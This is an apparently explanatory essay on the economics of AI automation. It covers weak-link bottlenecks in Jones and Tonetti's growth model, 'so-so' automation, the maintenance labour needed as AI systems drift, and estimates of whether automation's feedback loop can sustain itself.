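A weak link is a task that machines do badly and that limits the value of all the tasks they do well. If software typed every invoice instantly, the wholesaler would still have to wait for its clerks to settle disputes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some group of tasks in unlimited amounts:

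gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here s is the share of the economy's income that pays for those tasks, and σ is how easily tasks substitute for one another, as in the data model. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, based on many studies of how easily companies substitute machines for workers.

| Share of income that pays for the fully automated tasks | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
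| 2 per cent, roughly all software | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One-third, roughly all work done at a computer | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99 per cent | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Unlimited software would thus raise output by about 1 per cent. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so the early rounds of automation bring in the least money, even though the argument depends on them to fund the later ones.

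The history of computers suggests that revenue can behave this way. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. Customers bought far more computing but spent a smaller share of their income on it. Similarly, every office could end up using automated invoice entry while vendors earn little from it.

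Jones and Tonetti also find strong support for part of the argument. They asked an AI research tool to judge which tasks machines did in each decade, and estimate that the automated share of American business tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. Automating new tasks therefore mattered far more than improving machines at old ones. The result is fragile, however, because halving the estimated rate of automation cuts the 3.6-point gap to 0.1.

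They then simulate the future with a feedback loop much like the one in the argument, in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more ideas. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business, the loop's strength is 0.95, just short of sustaining itself. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been at the old growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the strength is 2.06, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

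With feedback at 0.95, growth in the simulation settles at 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 times the growth rate of the population, which supplies new workers from outside the feedback loop. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19 per cent a year, but it would take more than a century to get close to that rate.

Critics mostly dispute the speed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to this work, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because automation will reach the remaining tasks sooner. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, while even in the fast simulation machines gain on people by only 9.5 percentage points a year. The figures aren't equivalent, since a cheaper answer to a benchmark question does not make a whole task cheaper by the same factor. But historical rates could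 easily be too low for AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once the vast majority of weak links are gone, but argues that this requirement delays the gains.

Weak links also slow income growth more than they slow automation. As machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining ones become scarcer and wages for them rise, so automating them becomes more profitable. As in the data model, workers also move into those tasks and supply data on them. Weak links therefore lower the feedback ratio by shrinking early revenue, but raise it by increasing the profit from automating each remaining task.

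### Automation that saves little

Early rounds can also bring in little money because the machines are barely cheaper than people. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Self-checkout tills are a common example, since shops need fewer cashiers but customers do the scanning and still need help from staff.

The shared invoice reader saves the wholesaler $1 an invoice, or $72,000 a year. If it cost $1.45 an invoice, 5 cents less than a clerk, it would save only $3,600 a year. In both cases it replaces 300 hours of typing a month. The number of displaced hours is therefore a poor measure of how much money automation frees for the next project.

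Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. By the end of the decade, output would be about 1 per cent higher under the first estimate and about 7 per cent higher under the second.

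Jones and Tonetti's theory suggests that nearly all automation starts out so-so. A company switches to a machine when its cost falls to that of the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The savings grow if machines improve faster than people. If a worker costs a steady $1.50 an invoice, software that costs $1.45 and gets 10 per cent cheaper each year saves 5 cents an invoice at first and 64 cents after five years. So-so automation is therefore a lasting problem only where the machine stops improving, as self-checkout tills largely have.

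Automation that saves little can still bring money to the technology's suppliers. If the wholesaler pays $1.45 an invoice for software, almost all of the clerk's former pay now goes to a vendor, which spends much of it on computing. Chipmakers and data centres gain sales and experience. But the vendor has little profit left for research, and the wholesaler has little reason to start a second project soon.

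### Work that changes

Automated systems also lose value as the work around them changes. A new tax rule might cause errors in the wholesaler's invoice reader, a model update might break a check, or suppliers might start sending a new kind of document. Developers have to use part of each round's gains to restore what earlier rounds achieved.

Automation can level off well short of all tasks if systems fall out of date. In the example where outside help keeps each round at about 4 per cent of tasks, suppose 5 per cent of the automated tasks go back to people every round because their systems are out of date. Automation then levels off at 80 per cent of tasks, because 5 per cent of that is 4 per cent, the same as the gain each round.

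Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, build a theory around this kind of decay. In their model, some workers produce ordinary goods and services, and others keep AI useful by testing it, judging its answers, handling exceptions and updating its instructions. In the long run, the share of labour in the second group is

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)).

Here δ is the fraction of AI's capability that drift destroys each year, and γ is the percentage by which productivity rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. α is capital's share of income, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. When δ is zero, so is s, but with any drift some people always do this work, so there is "no last mile" after which the job is finished.

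The formula gives 6 per cent with values in the middle of the ranges that Ansari and colleagues chose: γ = 0.05, δ = 0.165, α = 0.365 and r = 0.04. They drew 200,000 random combinations from those ranges and got an average of 5.85 per cent, which they summarise as 5 to 7 per cent of labour. Four-fifths of the results were between 3.1 and 8.5 per cent.

The two values that matter most are not based on any measurement. Drift, the subject of the theory, has a surprisingly small effect. Raising δ across its whole range, from 0.08 to 0.25, increases the share only from 5.0 to 6.4 per cent, while raising γ from 0.02 to 0.08 increases it from 2.5 to 9.2 per cent. The estimate of 5 to 7 per cent therefore depends mainly on how much Ansari and colleagues assume AI capability adds to productivity.

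They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Ansari is the founder and chief executive of micro1, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations from human experts, and Esposito is its chief economist. The other two are at Berkeley and Harvard. Micro1's yearly revenue is running above $200 million, according to *Ali Ansari*, the company's profile of its founder. A month before the paper, Ansari (2026) argued in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* that spending on such work could one day pass $1 trillion a year. This is a good reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the formula wrong.

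The most important assumption is that only people can do the maintenance. In the model, AI cannot test, correct or update itself, although Cursor already retrains its model on users' reactions and AI agents built most of Echoverse. If machines did half of the maintenance, people's share would be smaller and could keep falling. Someone would probably still have to decide what counts as a good result when a company's policy or the law changes.

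Drift lowers the feedback ratio by using up part of each round's gains, but it also raises the ratio because the people who do the maintenance keep producing new data about the cases that machines get wrong. A small permanent maintenance workforce would provide data on the odd invoices and changed rules that simulations lack.

### What the evidence implies about the ratio

Estimates of the feedback fall on both sides of 1. The loop through AI research alone is about 0.6, or lower if engineers overstate their gains. Jones and Tonetti's loop through the whole economy is 0.95 if machines improve at the usual historical rate and about 2 if they all improve like computers. The figure of 2 rests on an assumption about the future. The estimates based on experience are all below 1, though 0.95 is close to it.

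The ratio today is probably even lower for feedback from automated jobs alone. Investors fund most AI spending, contracts keep much of customers' data from developers, and no study has shown that practice at easy jobs helps much with the hardest ones. This evidence fits the weak conclusion that some later automation gets better or cheaper, but it doesn't establish the strong one.

The ratio may also be rising, so an average over the past 18 months could understate its present value. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development by August. But slower growth in computing would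 weaken every feedback loop that depends on it, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Much of the uncertainty comes from figures that AI companies have but don't publish. Outsiders have few reliable estimates of the computing used to train models since 2024, so they cannot tell how fast algorithms have improved. They also don't know how developers divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. To measure the revenue loop, they would need to know how much extra revenue a given improvement in capability brings, beyond the growth that would have happened anyway. To test the argument about jobs, they would also need to know how much of that extra revenue comes from work machines have taken over rather than work they help people do.

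Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. The answers would show whether computing is the weak link in AI research, if managers can judge this better than technical workers have judged their own gains from AI.
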